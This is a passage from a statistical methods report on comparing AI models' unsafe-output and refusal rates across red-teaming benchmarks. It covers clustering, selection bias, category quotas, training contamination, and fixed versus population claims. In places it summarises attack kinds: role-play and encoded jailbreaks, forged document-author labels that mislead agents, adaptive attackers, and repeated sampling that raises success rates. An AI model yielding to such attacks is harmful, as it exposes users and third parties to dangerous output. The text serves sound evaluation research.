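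The correction can also change the rates, because it weights every group equally, however many prompts the group contains. On one Garak set, the raw success rates were 31% for Mamba-2.8B and 21% for Pythia-2.8B. With equal weighting, they were 26% and 24%. When people sorted the prompts into groups instead, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The ten-point gap in the raw rates therefore depended largely on how many variants of each attack the set contained.

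These results come from two small models and four narrow sets of attacks, so the factors may not apply to broader suites. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results. For HarmBench, Llewellyn and colleagues measured only how similar the prompts were, not how strongly the models' results were correlated.

Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found clusters in a Q test that also had other problems. The audited project compared ten combinations of model and prompt on chest X-rays. Each was meant to write a report on each of 30 studies, and software checked the reports for 14 findings. This made 420 possible blocks, of which 369 had results for all ten combinations.

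The original analysis removed missing results from each column separately and then matched the columns by position, so many rows after the first gap compared results for different findings or different X-rays. When Kozłowski matched the rows correctly, Q rose from 154.73 to 182.29.

That correction dealt with the mismatched rows but not with the clusters. Each study supplied up to 14 blocks, and two patients had contributed two studies each. Kozłowski therefore concluded that the usual chi-square curve gives no defensible p-value for a wider population. Three of the 30 studies lacked a report in one column, so the 369 blocks came from the other 27, about 14 per study. A correlation of 0.3 within studies would give a design effect of about 4.8 and reduce Q to about 38, still far above the 5% threshold of 16.9. With perfect correlation, Q would be about 13.3 and no longer significant, so the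 size of Q alone doesn't prove that the clusters are harmless.

Kozłowski withdrew the project's claims about model performance partly because of clusters and partly because of a coding error. Two of the ten columns should have compared different prompts for Claude, but the code used the same prompt for both.

### When to correct for clusters

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to correct for clusters depends on how units enter the sample and how they receive their treatments. They consider it a mistake to correct just because results within a cluster are correlated, as researchers often do. If a researcher draws people at random from a whole country, the ordinary standard error of their average income is correct even if people in the same region have similar incomes. Correcting for regions would make the confidence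 interval too wide.

The difference can be large. Abadie and colleagues used census data on 2.6 million people to estimate how much more people earn if they have attended college. Clustering by state made the standard error about 23 times as large as the ordinary one. Their own method, which takes into account that the data include every state, gave a standard error only about three times as large as the ordinary one.

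Every model in a comparison answers every prompt, so only the selection of prompts matters here. Suppose a researcher draws single prompts at random from a huge log of user requests. Many of the prompts may use the same popular jailbreak template, but Q needs no correction for this because the repetition reflects how common the template is in the log.

Suppose instead that the researcher draws 50 templates at random and writes ten prompts from each. Another draw would include different templates, each affecting ten rows at once. The researcher therefore needs a correction to make claims about the wider population of templates, but not to make claims about these 50 alone.

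By the same reasoning, SORRY-Bench needs no correction for clustering by its 44 categories if they cover all the harms a researcher cares about. But the 21 versions of each request form a cluster if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about other requests.

Abadie and colleagues point out that the data cannot show whether clustered sampling makes a correction necessary. The same table of zeros and ones could come from a random draw of either prompts or templates, so readers need to know how the researchers chose the prompts.

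Similar prompts do not invalidate a claim about a fixed suite if the models generate every answer separately. The p-value of 0.0004 in the duplicated-prompt example would be valid if the models had answered each copy afresh and the counts had happened to double, but it is wrong if the researcher copied the results. Greedy decoding would have the same effect as copying.

Random output can also come in clusters. In the radiology project, all 14 findings for an X-ray came from one generated report, so one unusual report could change many rows. Those rows would not be independent even for a claim limited to those studies.

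### Prompts that made a model fail

Red-teamers often try prompts on a model and keep the ones that work. Suppose a researcher does this with model A in the 200-prompt example, keeping only the 30 prompts that A answered unsafely.

| Model | Unsafe answers, all 200 prompts | Unsafe answers, selected 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (15%) | 30 (100%) |
| B | 40 (20%) | 22 (73%) |
| C | 44 (22%) | 24 (80%) |

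Model A was the safest on the full suite, but it is the worst after this selection, which leaves only prompts it answered unsafely. Q is 10.4, with a p-value of about 0.006, so the evidence for a difference looks even stronger than before. But the shuffling behind Q assumes that a safe answer on a given prompt could have come from any model, and on these prompts none could have come from A.

The researcher can remove part of the error by collecting new answers from A. If all the models are equally likely to answer any given prompt unsafely, A's new rate will on average match the others. But if A has particular weaknesses, the selected prompts will still concentrate on them. In the invented population of role-play, encoded text and plain requests, all three models average 30% unsafe answers. On prompts that A failed once, A would fail again 46% of the time and C would fail 28% of the time.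 B has the same weaknesses as A, so it would also fail 46% of the time, even though its answers weren't used to select the prompts.

Cui and colleagues built the harder subset of OR-Bench from safe prompts that at least three of their largest models had refused. They give six examples of the models used for this filter, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. They then drew about 1,000 of the refused prompts at random and tested 32 models on them. The random draw makes the subset representative of the prompts that passed the filter, but not of the full set of 80,000 prompts.

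| Model | Named as part of the filter | Refusal rate, full set | Refusal rate, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0301) | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost four times as often as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but Claude refused much more often on the hard subset. The order of the Llama 2 models also reversed, and Cui and colleagues suggest that the way the subset was built may be the reason. They say the full set better reflects normal use.

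The difference in labelling methods explains very little of the reversal. The researchers labelled refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 on the hard subset, but when they applied both methods to the same sample of answers, the results differed by only 0.2 points for Claude 3 Opus and 0.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Choosing prompts by whether models refuse them is unfair mainly when only some of the compared models were used to choose them. Suppose seven models each independently refuse 10% of safe prompts. If a researcher keeps only the prompts that at least three of the first six refused, those six will average a refusal rate of at least 50% on the selected prompts, while the seventh will still refuse 10%.

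If the filter had counted refusals by all seven models equally, it would not have favoured any of them. Shuffling within rows would still give an exact test of the same-probability null, because the filter would depend only on the row totals. The rates would still be much higher than on ordinary prompts, and differences between the models could grow or shrink. In the 200-prompt example, keeping only the 34 prompts on which at least two models failed preserves the order of the models but reduces Q from 7.8 to 4.0, which is not significant.

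OR-Bench's earlier safety vote may also favour some models. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro decided which prompts were safe enough to include. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of the vote because it classified many more prompts as harmful and agreed with Llama 3 70B only 56% of the time. Some of Claude's refusals therefore count as errors because its classifications differ from those of the voting models. Cui and colleagues argue that this bias is limited, since a model's ability to judge prompts is distinct from how cautiously it answers them.

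### Category quotas

Quotas ensure that a suite covers rare harms, but they also set each harm's weight in a model's average. Suppose two models have these unsafe-output rates in two categories.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 25% |
| Average with equal quotas | 25% | 22.5% |
| Average with 80% in category 1 and 20% in category 2 | 16% | 21% |

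A looks worse with equal quotas and better with the 80/20 mix. The order changes when category 1 makes up 60% of the prompts. The results in both categories are valid, and each average is correct for its mix of prompts.

A longer suite with the same quotas would not solve the problem. If the models fail independently of each other within each category, 10,000 prompts split equally would give a McNemar statistic of about 17.6 and a p-value of about 0.00003. This would be strong evidence that A has the higher rate with equal quotas, but that conclusion would be wrong for a population with the 80/20 mix.

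Small changes in quotas can also reverse the order of real models. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did not comply with 78.5% of the 200 prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B did not comply with 77.4% of the 199 that the judge could classify. The two models differed most on specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, where the rate was 20% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama. Only ten prompts, or 5% of the suite, were in this category. If it had made up 10% and nothing else had changed, the overall rates would have been about 75.4% for GPT-4o and 77.5% for Llama. Both gaps are small, so it is safer to conclude that the two models refuse different things than that one refuses more often.

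Equal quotas do not match how people use chatbots. Li and colleagues found that the unsafe prompts in the real conversations were heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation, so they set a cap. Prompts from real users would better estimate how often a model produces unsafe output in ordinary use, but they would give little weight to rare requests that could do enormous harm, such as those about weapons. Xie and colleagues chose equal numbers because failures in neglected categories can be just as serious.

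A model's overall score also depends on how the benchmark defines its categories. HarmBench devotes 100 of its 400 text behaviours to copyrighted material, so they make up a quarter of a model's text score. If a later suite split one broad category into five narrow ones with equal quotas, that kind of harm would count five times as much relative to any other category.

Quotas can make the p-value too large rather than too small. If a researcher draws prompts at random within each category, every sample has the same mix of categories, so Cochran's Q can be too conservative, as it was for the fixed mix of role-play, encoded and plain prompts. This applies only to the average refusal rate for that mix, so it is no safeguard if the researcher needs the average for a different mix.

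### Prompts that developers may have trained on

Once a suite is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. Suppose models A and B both give unsafe answers to 20% of new red-team prompts. A's developer, unlike B's, has trained its model to refuse the 200 prompts in a public suite, which lowers A's rate of unsafe answers on those prompts to 5%. On average, A gives 10 unsafe answers on the suite and B gives 40.

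If the two models' failures are independent, only A answers unsafely on about 8 prompts, and only B does on about 38. McNemar's statistic is then about 19.6, with a p-value of about 0.00001. This result is correct for the suite, where A is safer, but misleading for new prompts, on which the models are equally unsafe.

No test on the same table can distinguish a model that is safer in general from one that has learned these particular prompts, because both could produce exactly the same zeros and ones. The two explanations predict different results only for prompts outside the table. Adding more public prompts or more answers to each one would make the measured difference more precise without showing its cause.

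Training on a suite may teach a model to refuse similar harmful requests elsewhere, so the improvement it produces is not always misleading. The comparison is biased to the extent that the model improves more on the public prompts than on the population of interest and other models do not benefit similarly. If all the developers had trained on the suite to the same degree, every rate might be too low while the order of the models stayed correct.

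Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's 510 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and kept 410 for testing. They forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. But all the behaviours are public, and an evaluator usually can't check what a company used in training.

Exposure can also differ between generations of models. SORRY-Bench had been public for about two years when Li and colleagues used its prompts to compare models from 2024 to 2026, so developers of the newer models had more opportunity to train on those prompts. An apparent improvement over time could come partly from such training, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

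Exposure to public prompts does not seem to have completely changed the rankings of earlier models. Cui and colleagues compared refusals on their new set of harmful prompts with refusals on AdvBench, an older public suite. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.991. If only some developers had trained extensively on AdvBench, the rankings should have been less similar. A high correlation across many models could still hide a large bias for one of them, and the result does not cover models trained since.

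Hidden prompts provide a more direct check. If model A does much better on AILuminate's practice prompts than on its hidden ones, the hidden prompts may be harder. That explanation becomes less likely if model B's rate is similar on both sets. The check therefore compares how much each model's rate changes between the two sets, and it requires answers to prompts that neither developer has seen.

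## Whether results on a fixed suite support wider claims

Some researchers treat benchmark prompts as a random sample even when nobody drew them at random. They argue that readers want to know about the models, not about 200 particular prompts, and that another suite would have given different numbers. They conclude that the uncertainty in a result must reflect both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the models' answers.

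The prompts do not automatically count as a random sample just because readers may want a wider claim and other suites may well give different numbers. A p-value that assumes random sampling is hard to interpret if the prompts were not chosen that way. Psychologists have argued about the same reasoning since the 1960s, applied to words instead of prompts.

### An older dispute about word lists

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people read concrete nouns, such as "table", faster than abstract ones, such as "truth". Each participant reads ten of each. Even if people read both kinds equally fast on average, they read some words faster than others. If reading times vary between words with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the averages of two random lists of ten will typically differ by about 22 milliseconds. With enough participants, this gap will be statistically significant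 in a test that allows only for differences between people. It will also appear in a new group of participants who read the same words.

The usual analysis of a language experiment treats participants as a random factor, standing for a wider population, but treats the words as a fixed factor, as if no other words were of interest. Its conclusions then apply only to those words. E. B. Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a term Thom Baguley explains in *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics. Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005) found the same mistake widespread in Dutch research on texts, and they quote Clark's judgment that "almost everyone" in language research had made it.

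Clark's remedy combines two standard tests. One, F1, averages over the words and treats participants as random. The other, F2, averages over the participants and treats words as random. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2).

Many researchers instead required only that F1 and F2 both be significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, showed that this rule produces too many positive results. For example, if F1 and F2 are both 6, each exceeds the usual threshold of about 4, but min F′ is only 3.

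Raaijmakers and colleagues also argued that the right analysis depends on details of the design, such as whether the researchers matched the items across conditions. In the noun experiment, each condition has its own words, so a difference between words can look like a difference between conditions. In a model comparison, every model answers the same prompts, which makes Clark's problem milder but does not remove it. *A further look at "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) considers the case where only some items show the effect. The equivalent for a prompt suite is that the models differ on only some prompts.

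### What readers want to know

Most readers want to know about more than the suite, but some need only the results on the suite itself. For example, a company may want to check that an updated model still refuses 200 requests that caused trouble in the past.

Meuffels and van den Bergh argue that whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher who compares two ways of teaching writing should include several teachers for each and treat them as random, because the question is not about those teachers in particular. In a study of whether inspiring teachers get better results, the type of teacher is fixed. In *Statistical models*, a guide for linguists, Sönning likewise says that treating a factor as fixed and treating it as random both give valid conclusions but answer different questions.

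*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, applies the same distinction to AI. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Benchmark accuracy corresponds to a fixed-suite claim and generalized accuracy to a population claim. The report studies correct answers, but the same definitions work for unsafe ones.

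People comparing the same models may care about different populations of prompts. A shop that wants a customer service chatbot cares about what its customers will type, while a biosecurity official cares about rare requests from dangerous people. An analysis that treats the suite as a random sample would give both the same interval, although the two populations have little in common.

### How much another suite would change the result

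Another suite would usually give different unsafe-output rates, but a comparison depends on the gaps between models. If model B is 10 percentage points more likely than model A to give an unsafe answer on every prompt, any suite will show an average gap of about 10 points. The choice of prompts adds uncertainty to the gap only if the gap varies from prompt to prompt, which statisticians call a model-by-prompt interaction.

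In an invented example with a strong interaction, two models each answer 200 prompts 20 times. B's unsafe-output rate is 3 points higher on average, but the true gap has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts. If the variance of a single answer averages 0.1, the 95% intervals for the average gap are as follows.

| Claim | 20 answers per prompt | 200 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 prompts | 1.6 to 4.4 points | 2.6 to 3.4 points |
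| A population from which they are a random sample | −1.4 to 7.4 points | −1.2 to 7.2 points |

Model B is clearly less safe on the suite, but the data do not show which model is safer across the population of prompts. More answers to the same prompts would hardly help.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, describes results for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are widened to allow for the selection of questions. A common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

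How much uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and how much from variation between runs, depends on the task. In the NIST study, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one involving word problems about simple tables and the other judging whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more between questions on the table task, but more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logic task. If the tests were equally long, the table score would therefore tend to change more than the logic score with a new set of questions, and less with a new run of the same questions.

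### Whether prompts that nobody sampled can count as random

Edward Wike and James Church published comments on Clark's article in 1976, and other researchers responded in the same issue in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments*. The critics objected that calling materials random does not make them so if nobody sampled them. An experimenter who picks 20 suitable nouns has not drawn them at random from the language, so the variation among those nouns may be a poor guide to how the results would have differed with another experimenter's choice.

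The objection applies to curated suites, but it does not justify the analysis that Clark criticized. If the materials are not a random sample, the fixed analysis still supports conclusions only about those materials. The objection also applies to participants in psychology experiments, who are often student volunteers, yet researchers routinely treat them as a random sample. Treating prompts the same way is at least consistent with that practice, though it may repeat the same mistake.

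Miller asks readers to imagine that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, in order to learn about the skill behind the answers. This assumption is explicit and allows the use of standard formulas. However, nobody can inspect the population or draw from it again, so it can only be described as "questions like these".

In an invented example from Miller's paper, a model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points on the multilingual test MGSM, although this gap is not significant. The MATH interval allows for a different draw of MATH-like problems but not for a different kind of mathematics test, so it cannot show that Galleon is better at mathematics in general.

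Miller's supposition also changes the case for greedy decoding. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population of questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of a score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of questions and 1/6 from random output. Repeated answers can remove the second part. Greedy decoding also removes it, but it turns every probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance from the choice of questions to 1/4. The result for the population is therefore no more precise than with one sampled answer per question, and repeated answers can't improve it.

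The supposition's main weakness is that it ignores bias in how researchers chose the prompts. In the earlier 200-prompt example, model C's unsafe-output rate was 7 points higher than model A's, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.9. If the choice of prompts exaggerated this gap by 4 points, the gap in the population is 3 points, which the interval still includes. With 2,000 prompts collected the same way and the same rates, the interval would run from 5.4 to 8.6 points and exclude the correct value. The calculation is still useful because it can expose a gap that depends on a few prompts, but it gives only the uncertainty that would remain if the selection were unbiased.

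Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position to Miller's in *SUDOBENCH*, which tests whether AI agents act only on requests that someone has the authority to make. The suite has 135 pairs of scenarios, 45 for each of three kinds of attack. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other, because the user's permissions or the author of a document has changed. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both halves right. They tested ten models with and without information about permissions and authors, and compared the conditions with McNemar's test. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels that identified a document's author led to 19 more passes among the 45 pairs that depended on this information, and no pair changed from a pass to a failure.

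Siu and colleagues wrote the scenarios by hand rather than drawing them from a population. They therefore state that their p-values concern only whether the added information changes results on these scenarios, not on all possible authorization scenarios. This reading of the tests is valid because the models generated their answers with ordinary random settings. The bootstrap intervals fit it less well. Each scenario ran only once, so the bootstrap could only resample the scenarios, which treats them as draws from a larger population. For Sonnet, the improvement was 42 points, with an interval from 29 to 58, which is probably too wide for a claim about the 45 pairs alone.

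The paper's broader claim is that models are unreliable at deciding what they are authorized to do and that the surrounding software should make these checks. No p-value for the 135 pairs can establish this. A second suite of 45 pairs, set in a hospital instead of a consulting firm, supports the claim better. The relevant information improved results for every kind of attack in both settings, but the pass rates differed considerably between them.

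| Kind of attack | Consulting firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for something they may not do | 51.8% | 39.3% |
| A document comes from an unverified author | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| A trusted colleague's document asks for something not permitted | 50.2% | 64.0% |

Siu and colleagues therefore expect comparisons between conditions and models to transfer better than absolute rates. A result from one more setting by the same research team is modest evidence, but it tests the wider claim directly and doesn't assume that the first suite was a random sample.

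Prompts are only one of the choices a study makes. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued in *The generalizability crisis* (2022) that psychologists make broad verbal claims from studies that fix the task, the instructions and the place as well as the stimuli. Similarly, a model comparison that treats prompts as random usually still holds the system prompt and the judge fixed. Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç replied in *There is no generalizability crisis* that nobody can define the universe of all possible ways to study a psychological concept. They preferred established methods, such as trying to show that a theory is false. "All harmful prompts" is just as hard to define, which favours testing on deliberately different suites over calculating a single interval meant to cover everything.

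### Defining the population before comparing rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many comparisons would be invalid even without sampling error. They study attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. A higher observed rate describes what happened in an experiment, but the claim that one system is less safe than another uses the observed rates to estimate quantities in a wider population and assumes that those quantities reflect safety.

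They consider such a comparison meaningful only if the population quantities are comparable and the observed rates measure them accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that researchers make the quantities explicit by writing down a probabilistic threat model. In it, researchers state what counts as an unsafe answer, which distribution of harmful goals is of interest, and what the attacker knows and can do. This replaces "prompts like these" with a defined population that readers can examine and criticise. Defining the population does not make the prompts a random sample from it, but readers can see where the prompts differ from it.

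Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study's set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while two were clearly allowed and seven were borderline. A random sample from a population of such prompts would satisfy the textbook assumption for Q, but the result would reveal little about safety.

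### A checklist that is the whole population

In some cases, the suite contains every prompt of interest. A contract might list 200 exact requests that a chatbot must refuse. Sönning describes fixed and random factors as two ends of a scale that depends partly on how much of the population the researcher has observed. The standard formula for sampling from a finite population makes this precise. If a researcher draws n prompts at random from a list of N, the variance of an average across prompts is

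(1 − n/N) × S²/n,

where S² is the variance across the whole list. The factor 1 − n/N is close to 1 when the list is much longer than the sample, and it is zero when the researcher uses the whole list.

If models A and C in the 200-prompt example used greedy decoding, and the 200 prompts were a random sample from a checklist, the interval for the 7-point gap would depend on how many prompts the checklist contains.

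| Prompts on the checklist | 1 − n/N | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 2.1 to 11.9 points |
| 400 | 0.5 | 3.5 to 10.5 points |
| 250 | 0.2 | 4.8 to 9.2 points |
| 200 | 0 | exactly 7 points |

Q needs the same adjustment. If the models have equal average refusal rates over the checklist, Q averages about (k − 1) × (1 − n/N) instead of k − 1. If the checklist has 400 prompts, the researcher should therefore divide the Q of 7.8 by 0.5, which gives 15.6. If it contains only the 200 prompts in the suite, there is no sampling error to test.

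The factor applies only to uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the models generate answers at random, their results will still vary even when the suite covers the whole checklist. The population also depends on what the items represent. A company's policy may list 200 forbidden kinds of request, but users can word each one in countless ways. A suite with one prompt for each kind covers every kind but only a tiny share of the wordings.

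### Prompts generated from templates

A template grammar is a set of rules for building prompts from interchangeable parts. For example, a program that combines 12 role-play stories, 50 harmful requests and 8 ways of encoding text can produce 4,800 prompts. If a researcher draws 200 of these at random, they satisfy the textbook assumption that the blocks are a random sample from the population, which here is the 4,800 prompts. The researcher can also run all 4,800, which removes the sampling error.

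Baguley reports a similar idea from Clark, who suggested giving each participant a different random sample of words so that an ordinary analysis would include the variation between words. Baguley adds that conclusions extend only to the pool from which the researcher drew the items. This limit also applies to template grammars.

Attackers can use stories other than the 12 in the program. If a model fails on every prompt that uses one particular story and on no others, its unsafe-output rate over the grammar is exactly 1 in 12, or 8.3%. If the researcher had written 12 other stories, the rate could have been zero or much higher. For a claim about new stories, the sample has at most 12 independent units, even if the suite has thousands of prompts.

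A small number of units can also give false confidence. Sönning simulated repeated samples of five groups and calculated an interval for the wider population from each sample. The narrowest interval came from a sample whose five groups happened to be alike, and it missed the true value badly. A researcher with five templates could make the same error, because five templates give a poor estimate of how much all templates vary.

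The program also weights every combination equally, which raises the same problem as category quotas. Because the researcher knows each prompt's parts, they can easily recalculate the rates with different weights, but someone still has to find out how often attackers use each part.

### The worst known prompts

Some suites deliberately collect the most effective known attacks. They are not meant to resemble ordinary use, so it makes no sense to treat them as a sample of it. They can still support a strong conclusion because, as Baguley notes, a single stimulus can disprove a claim that something is always the case. If a developer says that a model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, one verified failure disproves the claim without a p-value. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism of attack success rates.

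A perfect score is harder to interpret, because a model that resists all 50 of the worst known prompts may still fail on one that nobody has found. If the 50 prompts were a random sample, an interval from 0% to about 7% would be reasonable for the failure rate in the population, but that interval doesn't apply to prompts chosen because they were the worst. A researcher could argue that the model will do at least as well on easier prompts. This argument depends on knowing which prompts are easier for the model, and it may be wrong because the prompts that were worst for older models are not always the worst for new ones.

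Comparisons between models give even weaker support for wider claims. Suppose model A fails on 10 of the 50 prompts and model B on 20. B is more vulnerable to these known attacks, which is useful to know if attackers are likely to reuse them. But the result doesn't show that B fails more often in ordinary use or that its worst undiscovered failure is more serious than A's.

### Attackers who adapt to the model

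A skilled attacker changes tactics after seeing how a model responds, so the prompts depend on the model under attack, and no single population of prompts applies to all the models.

The invented population of role-play, encoded and plain prompts shows how this can mislead. Model A gives unsafe answers to 60% of role-play prompts, 20% of encoded ones and 10% of plain ones, for an average of 30%. Suppose another model, D, gives unsafe answers to 30% of each kind. A perfect random sample would correctly show that the two models have equal average rates. But an attacker who finds the kind of prompt that works best against each model and keeps using it would succeed on 60% of attempts against A and 30% against D. If A's developer then fixed the role-play problem completely, the attacker would switch to encoded prompts and succeed on 20% of attempts, although A's average over the old population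 would have fallen to 10%.

Siu and colleagues found that false labels hidden in documents misled models in 25 of 300 runs (8%). They used simple forgeries and warn that attacks which adapt to the model may succeed more often, so the rate applies to those forgeries and is not an upper limit for other attacks.

A threat model like the one Chouldechova and colleagues propose solves part of the problem. The researcher samples harmful goals instead of finished prompts, and applies the same attack procedure, with a fixed budget of attempts, to every model. Each goal is then a block, as each behaviour is in HarmBench. If the goals are a random sample, Q can support a claim about this attacker across the population of goals, under the same conditions on correlations as before.

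Attacks being compared need the same number of tries per prompt, just as models need the same number of answers per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for another. The first attack generated 392 answers to each prompt and kept the most promising one, while the second generated only one. In their own experiment, they asked a smaller Llama 2 model the original harmful questions 50 times each at a high temperature, and this succeeded at least once on 83% of 160 prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though a somewhat different judge scored the answers.

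Even a careful comparison of this kind covers only the attack procedure the researcher used. Attackers learn from published results and from each other, and developers change their models in response. A random sample of last year's attacks can give an accurate estimate for last year's attackers, but no finite-population correction or wider interval can account for methods that attackers invent later.

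## Matching the design and the analysis to the claim

No analysis can cover attacks nobody has invented yet, but researchers can decide what they want to claim before they collect any answers. The claim determines how many answers each prompt needs, where the prompts should come from, and which sources of random variation the standard error has to include.

| Claim | What to collect | What to compute |
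|---|---|---|
| Results of one greedy run on the suite | One answer per prompt | Rates and disagreements, no p-value |
| Average behaviour on the suite | Several answers per prompt | A standard error from variation within prompts |
| Behaviour on new templates or requests like those in the suite | Many groups of related prompts | Resampling or shuffling of whole groups |
| Behaviour on a defined population | A random sample of prompts | A standard error that includes variation between prompts |

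### Counting the results of a greedy run

If the models use greedy decoding and the claim concerns only the suite, the counts of unsafe answers and disagreements are enough. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluation statistics from the UK AI Security Institute, gives similar advice. The first question in its flowchart for choosing a method is whether the output is deterministic, and if it is, the recommendation is "No need for statistics".

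That advice is wrong for a population claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that answer 100 true/false questions with no randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52, but another 100 questions from the same source could easily reverse the order.

A few answers at temperature zero can also make models look safer than they are. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) first collected three such answers per prompt and found uniformly strong safety scores, but then found failures when it repeatedly sampled answers to identical prompts. If a prompt has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, ten answers will all be safe about 90% of the time, and a researcher needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one.

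### The variance of a difference between two models

Suppose models A and B each answer n prompts m times. On prompt i, their true probabilities of an unsafe answer are piA and piB, so the true difference is di = piB − piA. The observed difference is B's share of unsafe answers to that prompt minus A's.

A single answer has variance p(1 − p), and the average of m independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/m. For a given prompt, the observed difference therefore has variance wi/m, where

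wi = piA(1 − piA) + piB(1 − piB).

Let w be the average of wi over the prompts. This is the within-prompt variance. For a fixed-suite claim, the true differences do not change from run to run, so the average difference over n prompts has

variance for the suite = w/(n × m).

For a population claim, another sample would contain prompts with different values of di. If these have variance v across the population, each observed difference has variance v + w/m, and the average over n independently drawn prompts has

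variance for the population = (v + w/m)/n.

Suppose n is 200, m is 10, v is 0.04 and w is 0.12, and B's unsafe-output rate is 3 points higher than A's. The two formulas give these results.

| Claim | Variance | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These 200 prompts | 0.00006 | 0.77 points | 3.9 | 1.5 to 4.5 points |
| The population | 0.00026 | 1.61 points | 1.9 | −0.2 to 6.2 points |

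The same answers give strong evidence that B is less safe on the suite and inconclusive evidence about the population.

Both standard errors are easy to calculate. If a model gives x unsafe answers to a prompt out of m, where m is at least 2, then x(m − x)/(m(m − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). Adding the estimates for the two models gives wi, and averaging over prompts gives w. For a population claim, the researcher can divide the variance of the n observed differences by n, since those differences already include both kinds of variation.

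Estimating v alone requires subtracting w/m from the variance of the observed differences. In the example, the observed variance would average 0.052, of which 0.012 comes from random output. In Wang's test with five answers to each mathematics problem, the estimate of v without this correction was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They compared a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with three retrained versions, sampling eight answers per version to each of 200 test prompts. The most successful retraining lowered the unsafe-output rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, a reduction of 5.5 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6).

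They calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, keeping every version's answers to a prompt together. This method preserves the benefit of pairing, but the interval, like the bootstrap intervals of Siu and colleagues, is probably too wide for a claim about those 200 prompts alone.

### More prompts or more answers

A researcher who can draw new prompts must decide how many to use and how many answers to collect for each. With 2,000 answers per model and the same variances as before, the standard error for the population depends on the number of prompts.

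| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.61 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1.26 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.00 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.89 points |

If new prompts cost nothing, using a new prompt for each answer is always better than repeating one. If preparing and checking a prompt costs c times as much as collecting one answer from each model, the most efficient number of answers per model on each prompt is √(c × w/v). In the example, w/v is 3, so if c is 12, the most efficient number is six.

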